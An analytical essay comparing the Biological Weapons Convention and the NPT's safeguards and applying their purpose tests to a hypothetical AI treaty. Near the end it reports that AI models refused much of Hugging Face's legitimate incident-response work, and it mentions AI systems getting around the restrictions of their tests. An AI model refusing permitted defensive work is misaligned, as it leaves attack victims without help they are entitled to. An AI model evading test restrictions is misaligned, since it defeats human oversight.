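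The critics' reading seems better to me as a matter of drafting, since the other reading would let any state build biological bombs as long as it called them test articles. But a government that is barred from building a realistic weapon will know less about how to protect people from it. The CIA's model lacked some parts, which makes it a weaker case than a complete bomblet would have been.

The difficulty extends beyond bombs. Suppose a laboratory studies how long a cloud of bacteria remains dangerous in open air. Civil defence planners need the result to decide how far away to warn people, but an attacker could use it to plan a release. Because the experiment is the same in either case, outsiders can judge its purpose only from the circumstances, such as how much agent the laboratory keeps, whether anyone is building delivery systems in quantity, and whether the findings lead to vaccines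 and detectors. Openness also helps, but the United States had not mentioned these projects in its annual declarations to other parties. If Iraq had done the same work in secret, the United States would hardly have accepted that it was defensive.

A few weeks after the newspaper's report, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from a stock that Article I permits. Ivins died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

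### The failed protocol

The parties had by then spent ten years trying to add verification to the treaty. A group of government experts known as VEREX studied possible measures in the early 1990s, and in 1995 the Ad Hoc Group began negotiating a legally binding protocol. The draft of August 1999 would have required governments to declare certain facilities and programmes, including biodefence programmes. It would also have provided for visits and investigations of suspected breaches, and set up an organisation to run the system.

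Officials needed rules for declaring laboratories that they could apply without judging anyone's intentions. Whether a laboratory had to be declared would depend on something visible, such as its containment equipment or the agents it handled. Even these criteria were hard to define. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) contains three competing definitions of a high-containment laboratory, and delegates disagreed about whether bottling and packaging a vaccine counted as producing it.

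Delegations also disagreed about a more basic matter, whether the protocol should define terms in Article I such as "biological agents" and "hostile purposes". Some wanted definitions, arguing that nobody could verify compliance with undefined terms. Others argued that any definition would amend the convention without going through its amendment procedure, which the group had no mandate to do. An amendment to the BWC binds only the states that accept it, so the parties might have ended up with two versions of the central prohibition. Russia was the main advocate of definitions and of lists with threshold quantities. Western delegations worried that states would treat any quantity below a threshold as allowed.

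The draft gives some support to that worry. One proposed wording of the weapons clause included "loaded with" beside the treaty's "designed to use". A rule that covered only loaded weapons would have exempted empty biological bombs, including a finished version of the CIA's bomblet. But the advocates of definitions were also right that an inspectorate cannot work from a phrase like "other peaceful purposes" alone. The sensible compromise was to define precisely what governments had to declare and leave Article I as it stood. A narrow definition does less harm in the rules for declarations, because declaring something is not an admission of guilt.

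The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a compromise text in March 2001. In July the United States rejected it and said that no redrafting would fix the approach. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets and national security at risk. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations stopped.

The first of those objections had some force, since a state could keep an illegal laboratory off its list of declared sites. The second looked different six weeks later, when the newspaper disclosed three secret government biodefence projects. European governments had been willing to accept the text. Critics suspected that Washington wanted to protect this work from scrutiny. In any case, a government is in a weak position if it asks others to trust that its work is defensive but opposes every means of checking.

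### Declarations and complaints

The main instrument that remains is the annual declaration, which diplomats call a confidence-building measure. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI paper, give the participation figures up to the middle of 2025:

| Record of submitting declarations | Parties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every year since 2020 | 60 | 32% |
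| At least once since 2020, but not every year | 76 | 40% |
| Only before 2020 | 18 | 9.5% |
| Never | 35 | 19% |

The paper attributes the gaps mostly to a lack of staff and continuity. A government has to collect information from its health, agriculture, defence and other ministries, and in many countries the job falls to a few officials who soon move on. This explanation is plausible for small states. It also means that a missing declaration is poor evidence of a weapons programme. A complete declaration is also weak evidence of compliance, since the Soviet Union submitted declarations from 1987, when its weapons programme, Biopreparat, was near its peak.

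A party with a specific suspicion can ask for a formal consultative meeting under Article V. Cuba did so in 1997 over the crop pest that it accused the United States of spreading. The parties met in Geneva, and the officials who reviewed the evidence could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because of the time that had passed. Russia called another meeting in September 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. That meeting ended without agreement.

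Russia then became the first party to complain to the Security Council under Article VI, and proposed a commission to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Bijl and colleagues note that several governments accused Russia of using the BWC to spread disinformation. Their accusation is more convincing than Russia's, since Russia persuaded almost nobody. Still, the procedure left Ukraine without an independent finding that the charge was false, so a trusted inspectorate would be useful to wrongly accused states as well as to accusers.

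The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack, but not alleged development or stockpiling. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every UN member to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. Of the 193 members, 185 have filed the required initial report, but only 38 have submitted an action plan.

### The proposal for AI verification

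In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had resisted verification for more than two decades, and Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the declaration unexpected.

The details never came. Jean Pascal Zanders, who has followed BWC meetings for 29 years, reports in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that the United States submitted no working paper to the parties' meetings that December. At a lunchtime event in Geneva, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end of his speech but didn't connect it to AI. The other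 American speakers barely mentioned verification and avoided a question about how to make an AI system reliable enough for the job.

According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, such a system would be most immediately useful for analysis that requires no site visit. Software could read declarations in many languages, compare them with commercial and public information, and point out omissions. With access to trade records, it might detect a mismatch like the one between Iraq's imports and its hospitals' needs.

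A flagged mismatch is only a reason to ask questions, however. In Iraq, inspectors with legal powers asked them and rejected the first answers. Smith and colleagues point out that the BWC has no body to assess or challenge an algorithm's findings, and no agreed standards for choosing its data. They add that scientific publications and genetic databases are incomplete and easy to misread, and that peaceful and prohibited research often look the same. A government accused on the basis of a rival's software would presumably dispute both the software and the accusation. The people running a programme like Biopreparat would also have tried to keep its real work out of the data.

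### The working group

The more serious effort to strengthen the treaty began in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists the group's seven topics, which include compliance and verification, transparency, scientific advice and help with peaceful biology. The group missed its target of finishing in 2025. Russia then blocked the agenda of that December's annual meeting of the parties, and the group scheduled three further sessions for 2026.

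At the end of the August session, officials calculated that delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). However, no state is committed to any paragraph unless all states adopt the whole report. The draft would create two standing mechanisms, one to advise on science and technology and another to organise international cooperation and assistance. It would also create a further working group on verification.

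That further group has general support, but delegates have disagreed about what it should discuss. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February the United States wanted to confine it to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy old stocks. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some of them wanted verification to cover Article X, on sharing biology for peaceful purposes, so that exporters would have to account for the sales they refuse. Governments also disagreed about whether every verification measure has to be legally binding. In August they agreed on most of the wording about what the group might discuss by borrowing language from Article I.

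Iran and Russia have objected most persistently to the overall package, though the United States has also stood alone on several points. In August it questioned the words "legally-binding", less than a year after Trump promised a system that everyone could trust.

The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might work better, and Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice. If the session succeeds, the 2027 review conference can start the new bodies, and the parties will have agreed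 to discuss verification, which would put them in about the same position as in 1995.

### Scoring laboratories

The INTENT framework is meant to avoid the problem of proving intent. Assessors would score each facility from 1 (good) to 4 (bad) on each indicator, and the average would determine its tier. Tier 1 facilities have strong oversight and are open about their work. Tier 2 facilities are probably doing peaceful work but fall short of accepted standards. Tier 3 facilities clearly violate safety norms or conceal their research, and Tier 4 facilities show signs of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence.

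Bijl and colleagues hope governments will find a grade easier to accept than a verdict on whether they have breached the ban, since a poor score is not a formal accusation. A government that would never admit a breach might agree to fix a laboratory's record-keeping. Assessors could also act on dangerous carelessness without first deciding whether it hides a weapon.

The scoring is flawed, however, because it relies on the assumption that "intent can be implied by the absence of critical biosafety and biosecurity measures". A competent weapons programme has good reason to protect its workers and keep good records. Such a programme might score 4 for technical risk, 1 for oversight, 1 for negligence and, because it shows visitors a convincing civilian front, 3 for transparency. Its average would be 2.25. An honest but poor laboratory that scores 2, 3, 4 and 2 on the same measures would average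 2.75 and look worse. Letting a single very bad score trigger questions would partly fix this, but would also cause more false alarms.

The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Laboratories in poorer countries may fall short for lack of money, companies may fear espionage, and combining accidents with violations can blur the difference between them. The scheme would also need trained auditors and agreed evaluation methods, neither of which the BWC has.

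### Norm or invitation to cheat

Supporters of the BWC say it works as a norm, meaning that governments regard biological weapons as illegitimate and mostly behave accordingly. Guthrie argues in CBW Events that the treaty played a major part in keeping these weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators feared. No government today openly claims to have them. The Soviet Union spent heavily to hide its programme, and Yeltsin ordered an end to it after insiders exposed it.

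Opponents of unverified bans cite the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, violated it on an enormous scale for nearly two decades and faced no penalty under it. South Africa, also a party, ran a much smaller secret programme in the 1980s.

The ban's apparent success may also reflect the fact that most armies would have left biological weapons alone anyway. James Lewis, in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), argues that these weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and may infect the attacker. The history before 1972 partly supports him. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, before the treaty existed and without asking for verification, and his advisers doubted the weapons' military value. But the Soviet military evidently thought them worth decades of effort, so practical difficulty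 can't be the whole explanation.

I think "invites cheating" is too strong. Most of the 189 parties have probably complied because they never wanted the weapons, and a norm is enough for them. The norm also makes cheating harder for the others, who have to work in secret and deny everything. But the BWC has not stopped a powerful state that wanted biological weapons and assumed its rival was making them too. The definition in Article I was broad enough to cover the Soviet programme from the start, but nobody had the authority to inspect it, and the few governments with good intelligence had other reasons to keep quiet.

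## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits nuclear energy and forbids the bomb

The NPT forbids most states to build nuclear weapons but allows them nearly all the technology needed to build them, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep count of the nuclear material. Counting material is more useful for controlling nuclear weapons than biological ones, because every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are slow and expensive to make. A numerical limit on stocks would have done little for the BWC because microbes multiply.

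Civilian and military nuclear programmes share most of the same steps. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment, usually in centrifuges, raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for a typical weapon. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and chemical reprocessing separates it from the used fuel.

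### What the two classes of state promise

The treaty text, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet this definition. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

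Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. They may still help one another, as the United States has long helped Britain. Article II forbids the other parties to receive, "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them.

Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections used to check whether anyone has diverted civilian material to weapons. Article III also bars every party from supplying these states with nuclear material, or with specialised equipment for producing it, unless the material comes under safeguards. Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as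 they respect Articles I and II.

Article II bans objects regardless of their purpose, and it covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, so under a ban on weapons alone, a state could have built a bomb and claimed it was for excavation. In return, Article V promised states without such devices the benefits of peaceful explosions at low cost, but this promise was never fulfilled. India, which never joined the treaty, described its first nuclear test in 1974 as peaceful. Had India been a party, that description would have been no defence under Article II, though it would have mattered under a ban based on purpose.

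### Why enrichment stayed legal

In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that an international organisation control all atomic power, from raw materials to power plants, as Chesterman recounts in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), a paper on AI and international law. The Soviet Union rejected this scheme, which was much stricter than the NPT. In 1953 President Eisenhower suggested spreading the technology widely in return for promises not to seek the bomb, and the NPT follows his approach.

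In May 1968, after Australia asked what "manufacture" meant in the treaty, the American ambassador Adrian Fisher replied in writing. The Australian diplomat Shaw forwarded the reply from New York in *Cablegram from Shaw to Department of External Affairs* (Shaw, 1968). The United States had decided early on that the treaty could not ban all research and development that might contribute to a weapon, because such a ban would have restricted peaceful nuclear energy too much and "presented enormous verification problems". The treaty therefore allowed a peaceful programme under safeguards to enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that could fuel a reactor or a bomb. A state could even study the properties of plutonium metal.

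Politics also favoured a narrow ban. West Germany worried about the word "manufacture" because the Soviet Union had already made statements about what Germans should not be allowed to do in the nuclear field, according to a cable from Australia's Mission to the United Nations (1968). US officials had tried to reassure allies the year before, stressing in the Department of State's *Interpretations Regarding Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty Formulations* (1967) that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited", which implied that whatever it left out stayed legal. A ban on enrichment would probably have kept some industrial countries out of the treaty.

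### The undefined step

The treaty does not define "manufacture". Fisher replied that a comprehensive definition was not possible at that time, but gave some guidance. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, as would producing components that have no use except in a nuclear explosive. In less clear cases, facts showing that the purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance". Safeguards on an activity would help allay suspicion but would not prove that the activity was lawful.

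William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, gave the Senate nearly the same explanation, which specialists call the Foster criteria. The treaty bans an assembled bomb whatever its purpose, but under these criteria the legality of earlier work depends largely on why the state is doing it.

Weaponization, the steps that turn a dual-use capability into a usable weapon, falls mostly into this uncertain area. Research on explosives, fast electronics and computer modelling also has uses in mining, medicine or conventional arms. A government could do this research for other stated purposes and hold a large stock of safeguarded enriched uranium, while putting off any decision to build a bomb. It might then be months from a weapon without having clearly broken the treaty. *Cablegram from Bailey to Department of External Affairs* sets out a reading under which research for a peaceful purpose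 stays lawful even if it is also significant for making a nuclear explosive.

The vagueness of "manufacture" was partly deliberate. A cable from Australia's Department of External Affairs (1968) records American advice that discussing the term in the UN General Assembly would be unhelpful and might damage Australia's position. Australia was anxious not to fall behind other non-nuclear states in Asia, and a public debate could well have produced a stricter reading than it wanted.

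In Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear policy, concludes that Foster's criteria would have allowed almost anything short of building a bomb, provided that the state accepted safeguards and had peaceful intentions. Acton adds that nobody can determine intentions in practice, and he concedes that one official's testimony does not settle the law. The testimony is still good evidence, because the United States was one of the two main drafters, and Goldblat, who chronicled the BWC negotiations, wrote that the criteria had not been challenged.

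"Peaceful purposes" has no agreed definition. *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law journal article, gives the example of naval reactor fuel, which has a military but non-explosive use. The standard safeguards agreement lets a state remove this fuel from safeguards while a submarine is using it. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain, could be the first to use this exemption.

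### Turning a purpose into a quantity

Safeguards avoid many of these arguments because inspectors check whether the nuclear material that should be in a plant is still there, which doesn't require them to work out what a government intends.

The operator divides the plant into areas and keeps a edger of the nuclear material in each. At regular intervals the operator measures everything present, and inspectors compare the records with measurements of their own. The result is a balance:

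material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg. If the operator finds 519 kg, one kilogram is unaccounted for. The cause may be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft.

The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to judge how much a gap matters. Its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines this as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The glossary also estimates how quickly a state could turn each kind of material into metal parts for a weapon.

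| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | as for the metals | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | as for the metals | 1–3 months |
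| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

In setting these times, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built the factories it needs and has made and tested every other part of the bomb. Because the IAEA assumes that the state has already taken the undefined step, inspectors do not need to find out whether it employs weapon designers. They try to visit often enough to detect the loss of a significant quantity in time.

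The method is less exact than it appears in the table. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of one per cent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A thief who took a little at a time could go undetected within that margin. The glossary lists other tricks, such as borrowing material from another site during an inspection or replacing fuel with dummies. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and surprise visits.

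The size of the significant quantity is also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns that it is not the minimum needed for a bomb, although people often describe it that way. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore calculates that inspectors would have to visit about twice as often if the IAEA adopted the lower figure. The agency is chronically short of money, so the threshold depends on what member states will pay for as well as on physics.

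The NPT also does not limit how many significant quantities a state may own. Japan lawfully keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium, over a thousand significant quantities, on its own territory under safeguards. Even under inspection, a large stock shortens the time a state would need to build a bomb once it decided to.

### Research that uses no nuclear material

Accounting can detect diversion only of material that inspectors know about. Iraq, a party to the NPT, ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. *Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) require its non-nuclear-weapon members to permit inspection*, a Stanford analysis, argues that the treaty already entitled inspectors to look at undeclared activities, since a state could otherwise evade the ban by building bombs in plants it had not reported. In practice, the IAEA had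 concentrated on declared material. After the discoveries in Iraq, it sought broader powers, which it set out in the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997).

A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must tell the IAEA where it carries out or funds research related to the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the research uses no nuclear material. It must also describe its plans for the next ten years. For private research that the government does not fund or control, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, reprocessing and certain kinds of waste.

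Inspectors can ask to visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. But they may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and they must give the state a chance to explain anything that looks inconsistent. The state can also ask for arrangements to protect commercial secrets.

This extension matters because it lets inspectors learn about an enrichment method before anyone has enriched uranium with it, but it does not cover bomb design. The form issued by Myanmar's atomic energy department, DAE Myanmar (2018), lists the kinds of research to declare: conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical facilities (small test reactors), reprocessing and waste processing. All of these concern how a state makes and handles nuclear material. The protocol also excludes theoretical and basic scientific research. A team of physicists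 who only simulate explosions may therefore have nothing to declare, although their work is closer to a weapon than most of the research on the form.

Lists of technology also go out of date. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, notes that governments had never used the procedure for updating the protocol's annexes in a quarter of a century. The annex that lists the equipment whose export states must report reflects the technology of the 1990s. The protocol is also voluntary, so a state that wants to hide something can decline it, though more than 140 states have brought it into force.

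### The weapon work that Iran agreed not to do

The nearest thing to a list of forbidden weaponization work is in the 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The list is Section T of EEAS's *Annex 1 Nuclear Related Commitments*, which the European Union's diplomatic service published. Iran promised not to engage in work on:

- computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices;
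- certain systems for setting off explosives;
- certain instruments for recording explosions;
- a type of neutron source driven by explosives, and the special materials for it.

Detonation systems and recording instruments were banned unless a joint commission of the parties approved them for non-nuclear purposes and had them monitored. This exception was included because oil exploration laboratories, for example, use similar equipment. The bans on simulations and neutron sources had no exception, so Iran could not justify either by citing its purpose.

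Section T covers design and development as well as use, so it applies at a much earlier stage than Fisher's prototype. But the deal's text, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), states that its provisions set no precedent for other states or for obligations under the NPT, so "manufacture" remains undefined for everyone else.

Two years later, governments were arguing over whether anyone could verify compliance with the list. The IAEA's director, Yukiya Amano, said that "our tools are limited" and asked the parties for clarification. Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, replied that the agency reportedly thought it could do 90 to 95 per cent of the work under the Additional Protocol, and that another part of the deal let it demand access to any site. Russia opposed new tools because it did not want the IAEA to take on disarmament work.

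Inspectors also wanted precise specifications for the equipment of concern. Blanc objected that a specific list might in effect license Iran to work just below each threshold, the same objection Western delegations had raised to quantity limits in the BWC protocol. He preferred to investigate suspicious cases one by one. That is reasonable for detonation equipment, which an inspector can look at in context, but it helps much less with a computer model, which takes up no space and can run on an ordinary machine. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), a think tank in Washington, alleged that Iran had probably broken the ban on simulations, and acknowledged that cover stories for such work are hard to see through. The allegation is not an IAEA finding, but it shows how difficult this part of the list would be to enforce.

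### Iran and the limits of counting

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* describes open work with a plausible civilian rationale, including the enrichment plant at Natanz, and a smaller covert effort that filled technical gaps in weapon development. The IAEA believed that some covert modelling continued until 2009.

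The IAEA closed its inquiry into this work in December 2015 with a "final assessment", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The agency found that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills. The agency never had to decide whether this amounted to "manufacture".

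The 2015 deal added numerical limits that the NPT lacks. Iran could keep up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019) puts the uranium in that stock at 202.8 kg. About 7.4 kg of it would be uranium-235, roughly a tenth of a significant quantity for uranium enriched to that level. The Iran Primer's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015) shows that Iran accepted the limits as "voluntary measures" within a set timeframe, so its rights under Article IV did not change.

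The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

The IAEA's governing board declared on 12 June 2025 that Iran was in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because it had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and US intelligence agencies had said in March that it was not. Israel attacked on 13 June, arguing that Iran was close to having a bomb, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Inspectors had measured Iran's stock of enriched uranium to within a fraction of a kilogram, but governments still disagreed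 about what it was for.

Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. UN sanctions returned in September, and Iran declared the deal over in October. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the material at the bombed sites. A year later, the Assembly of Experts asked the authorities to study leaving the NPT.

Safeguards gave an early and accurate warning in this case, but they could not make Iran stop enriching uranium to 60 per cent, because doing so is not in itself illegal under the treaty. The attacks that followed left inspectors without much of their earlier knowledge of the programme. A rule that allows a state to get this close to a bomb depends on other governments agreeing how to respond.

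### Restraint in exchange for technology

Article IV promises non-nuclear states the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons. The IAEA helps to deliver this by training specialists and supporting work in medicine, agriculture and power generation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) treats such sharing as an incentive to join the treaty. It was probably not the main reason for joining among countries that already relied on American protection.

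The benefits of peaceful nuclear technology have been smaller than governments once hoped. Chesterman points out that electricity "too cheap to meter" never arrived, and that the technology did more for medicine and agriculture. The link between receiving nuclear technology and forgoing the bomb has also weakened. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India, which had built the bomb outside the treaty, from their rule against supplying states that do not accept full safeguards.

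Article X of the BWC makes a similar promise, requiring parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. But no agency with a substantial budget carries it out. The nuclear bargain also gives exporters a clear condition to impose, since a buyer must accept safeguards on the material. The BWC has no safeguards, so each exporter decides for itself whether to trust a customer. Since 1985 a group of mostly Western exporters has coordinated its controls on biological and chemical goods through the Australia Group, and Iran, among others, complains that this restricts legitimate trade. The dispute over Article X in the BWC working group comes partly from this difference between the two treaties. Joining the BWC also gives a country little extra access, because most biological knowledge reaches it through universities, journals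 and ordinary commerce.

### Unequal duties and the right to leave

The most persistent complaint about the NPT is that it treats states unequally. Dombey, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, quotes President de Gaulle of France, who said it would only strengthen "the monopolies of the great powers". France and China joined in 1992, with the privileged status of nuclear-weapon states.

The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards voluntarily, at facilities they select. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that their agreements also let them withdraw material from those safeguards. Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no deadline. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states lost the chance to make a later renewal depend on progress towards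 disarmament. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

The NPT let the nuclear powers keep their weapons because they would not have given them up in 1968, and without them no nuclear-armed state would have promised not to spread the bomb. The BWC avoids the complaint of inequality by binding all its members equally, but the United States had already decided it could do without biological weapons.

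Article X of the NPT lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The state must explain its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council, but it makes the decision alone. The BWC has a nearly identical clause.

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to let them see two suspected waste sites, gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, and suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear device in 2006. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

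Accounting also worked in North Korea's case, since inspectors noticed that the figures did not match. But North Korea had obtained its reactor and learned how to use it while the treaty permitted both, and leaving did not oblige it to give up either. Any treaty that allows the technology and forbids only the weapon carries the risk that a member will acquire the technology legally and then leave.

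### An international agency for AI

Chesterman proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would copy the nuclear bargain. Countries with the most advanced AI would get some assurance that its dangerous forms would not spread, and the rest would get help in using it for development. He likens the "AI for Good" conferences of the UN's telecommunications agency to Eisenhower's programme.

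The agency would enforce a few red lines and leave most standards to industry. Chesterman's main red line was the weaponization of AI. By this he meant lethal autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control" or, more broadly, any system that poses a real risk of being uncontrollable. For the broader category, he expected states to agree to the principle of human control and then review periodically whether research needed limits. He also wanted every AI system to be traceable to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

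Chesterman's proposal borrows the IAEA's bargain more successfully than its method of measurement. Inspectors can weigh plutonium without knowing what it is for, but a "real risk" of losing control is a matter of judgement, and experts disagree about it. Chesterman offers no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", and he does not build his agency around AI chips, which are usually proposed as the counterpart to fissile material. In 2021, when he was writing, he saw no immediate danger of an uncontrollable AI, so a periodic review seemed soon enough. That looks slow after this year's incidents, in which AI systems got around the restrictions of their tests.

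The exchange of benefits would also be harder to arrange for AI. Nuclear suppliers could refuse to sell a reactor to a country that rejected safeguards, but anyone can already download capable AI models, and an agency could not take them back. The leading states could still withhold their best models and advanced chips, but they would have to agree to do so together and to supply them to countries that complied.

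Chesterman observes that no country yet has a status in AI like that of a recognised nuclear power, and suggests smallpox as another precedent for such privilege. After the disease was eradicated, only the United States and Russia kept official stocks of the virus. An AI agency that let Washington and Beijing keep systems it denied to others would invite de Gaulle's objection, but without that privilege the two might refuse to join. Their power would be hard to avoid in any case because, as Wasil and colleagues explain, the IAEA can report a violation but depends on the Security Council to impose sanctions, and both countries have a veto there.

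The most modest part of Chesterman's proposal, and perhaps the easiest to adopt, is that states should have to report AI emergencies that could harm other countries. They already have a similar duty to report serious nuclear accidents, under a treaty they concluded after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. He does not expect governments to volunteer bad news, since the Soviet Union at first kept quiet about Chernobyl. But he thinks states will probably accept such a duty soon after the first true AI emergency, if they have not done so before.

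## Applying a purpose test to AI

No government has formally proposed an AI provision modelled on BWC Article I, so the text below is illustrative. Like Article I, it has one clause for the dual-use item and another for the weapon.

> **Illustrative clause.** Each Party undertakes never in any circumstances to develop, train, otherwise acquire, retain or run:
>
> (1) AI models of types and with capabilities that have no justification for scientific, commercial, protective or other peaceful purposes;
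>
> (2) software, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such models for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

"Train" and "run" are additions to the BWC's wording. Without "run", a government could say it had only used a model through another company's servers and had never held it. "Capabilities" replaces "quantities" because a model is a file, and anyone with one copy can make more. As under the BWC, the holder would have to supply the justification.

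### Five cases

This clause would permit a vaccine company to train, keep and run a protein-design model, which proposes proteins with a desired shape, such as a fragment of a virus that prepares the immune system for the whole virus. If a military laboratory obtained the same model to design a toxin for use against an enemy, the clause would forbid the laboratory to hold it, because the company's justification does not transfer to the next holder. This would improve on the BWC, which covers a toxin once somebody has made it but hardly covers the earlier design work on a computer.

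The clause does not settle what obligations the company has if it publishes the model's weights. The company's purpose was peaceful throughout training, but others may use the model for their own purposes, even years later. Unlike a laboratory that sends out a bacterial culture, the company does not know everyone who receives the weights, and it may never learn how they are used.

A bank that uses a model to find flaws in its own software is also within the rules. OpenAI (2026) argues that security teams need highly capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do and to understand how an attacker might combine them. An intelligence agency that used the same model to prepare the shutdown of a foreign power grid would be in breach. But the clause does not settle whether an agency may use it to read a foreign ministry's mail. Governments routinely spy on one another, and many would refuse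 to sign a treaty that classed this as hostile.

An outsider who saw only what a user typed might not be able to tell the bank from an intruder. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, turned to Anthropic's models for help responding to a break-in. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the models refused much of the work because of their safeguards, so the company switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. An inspector would have more information than a model does, such as who owns the systems under examination. Even so, the safeguards obstructed the victim of an attack because its requests looked too much like an attacker's.

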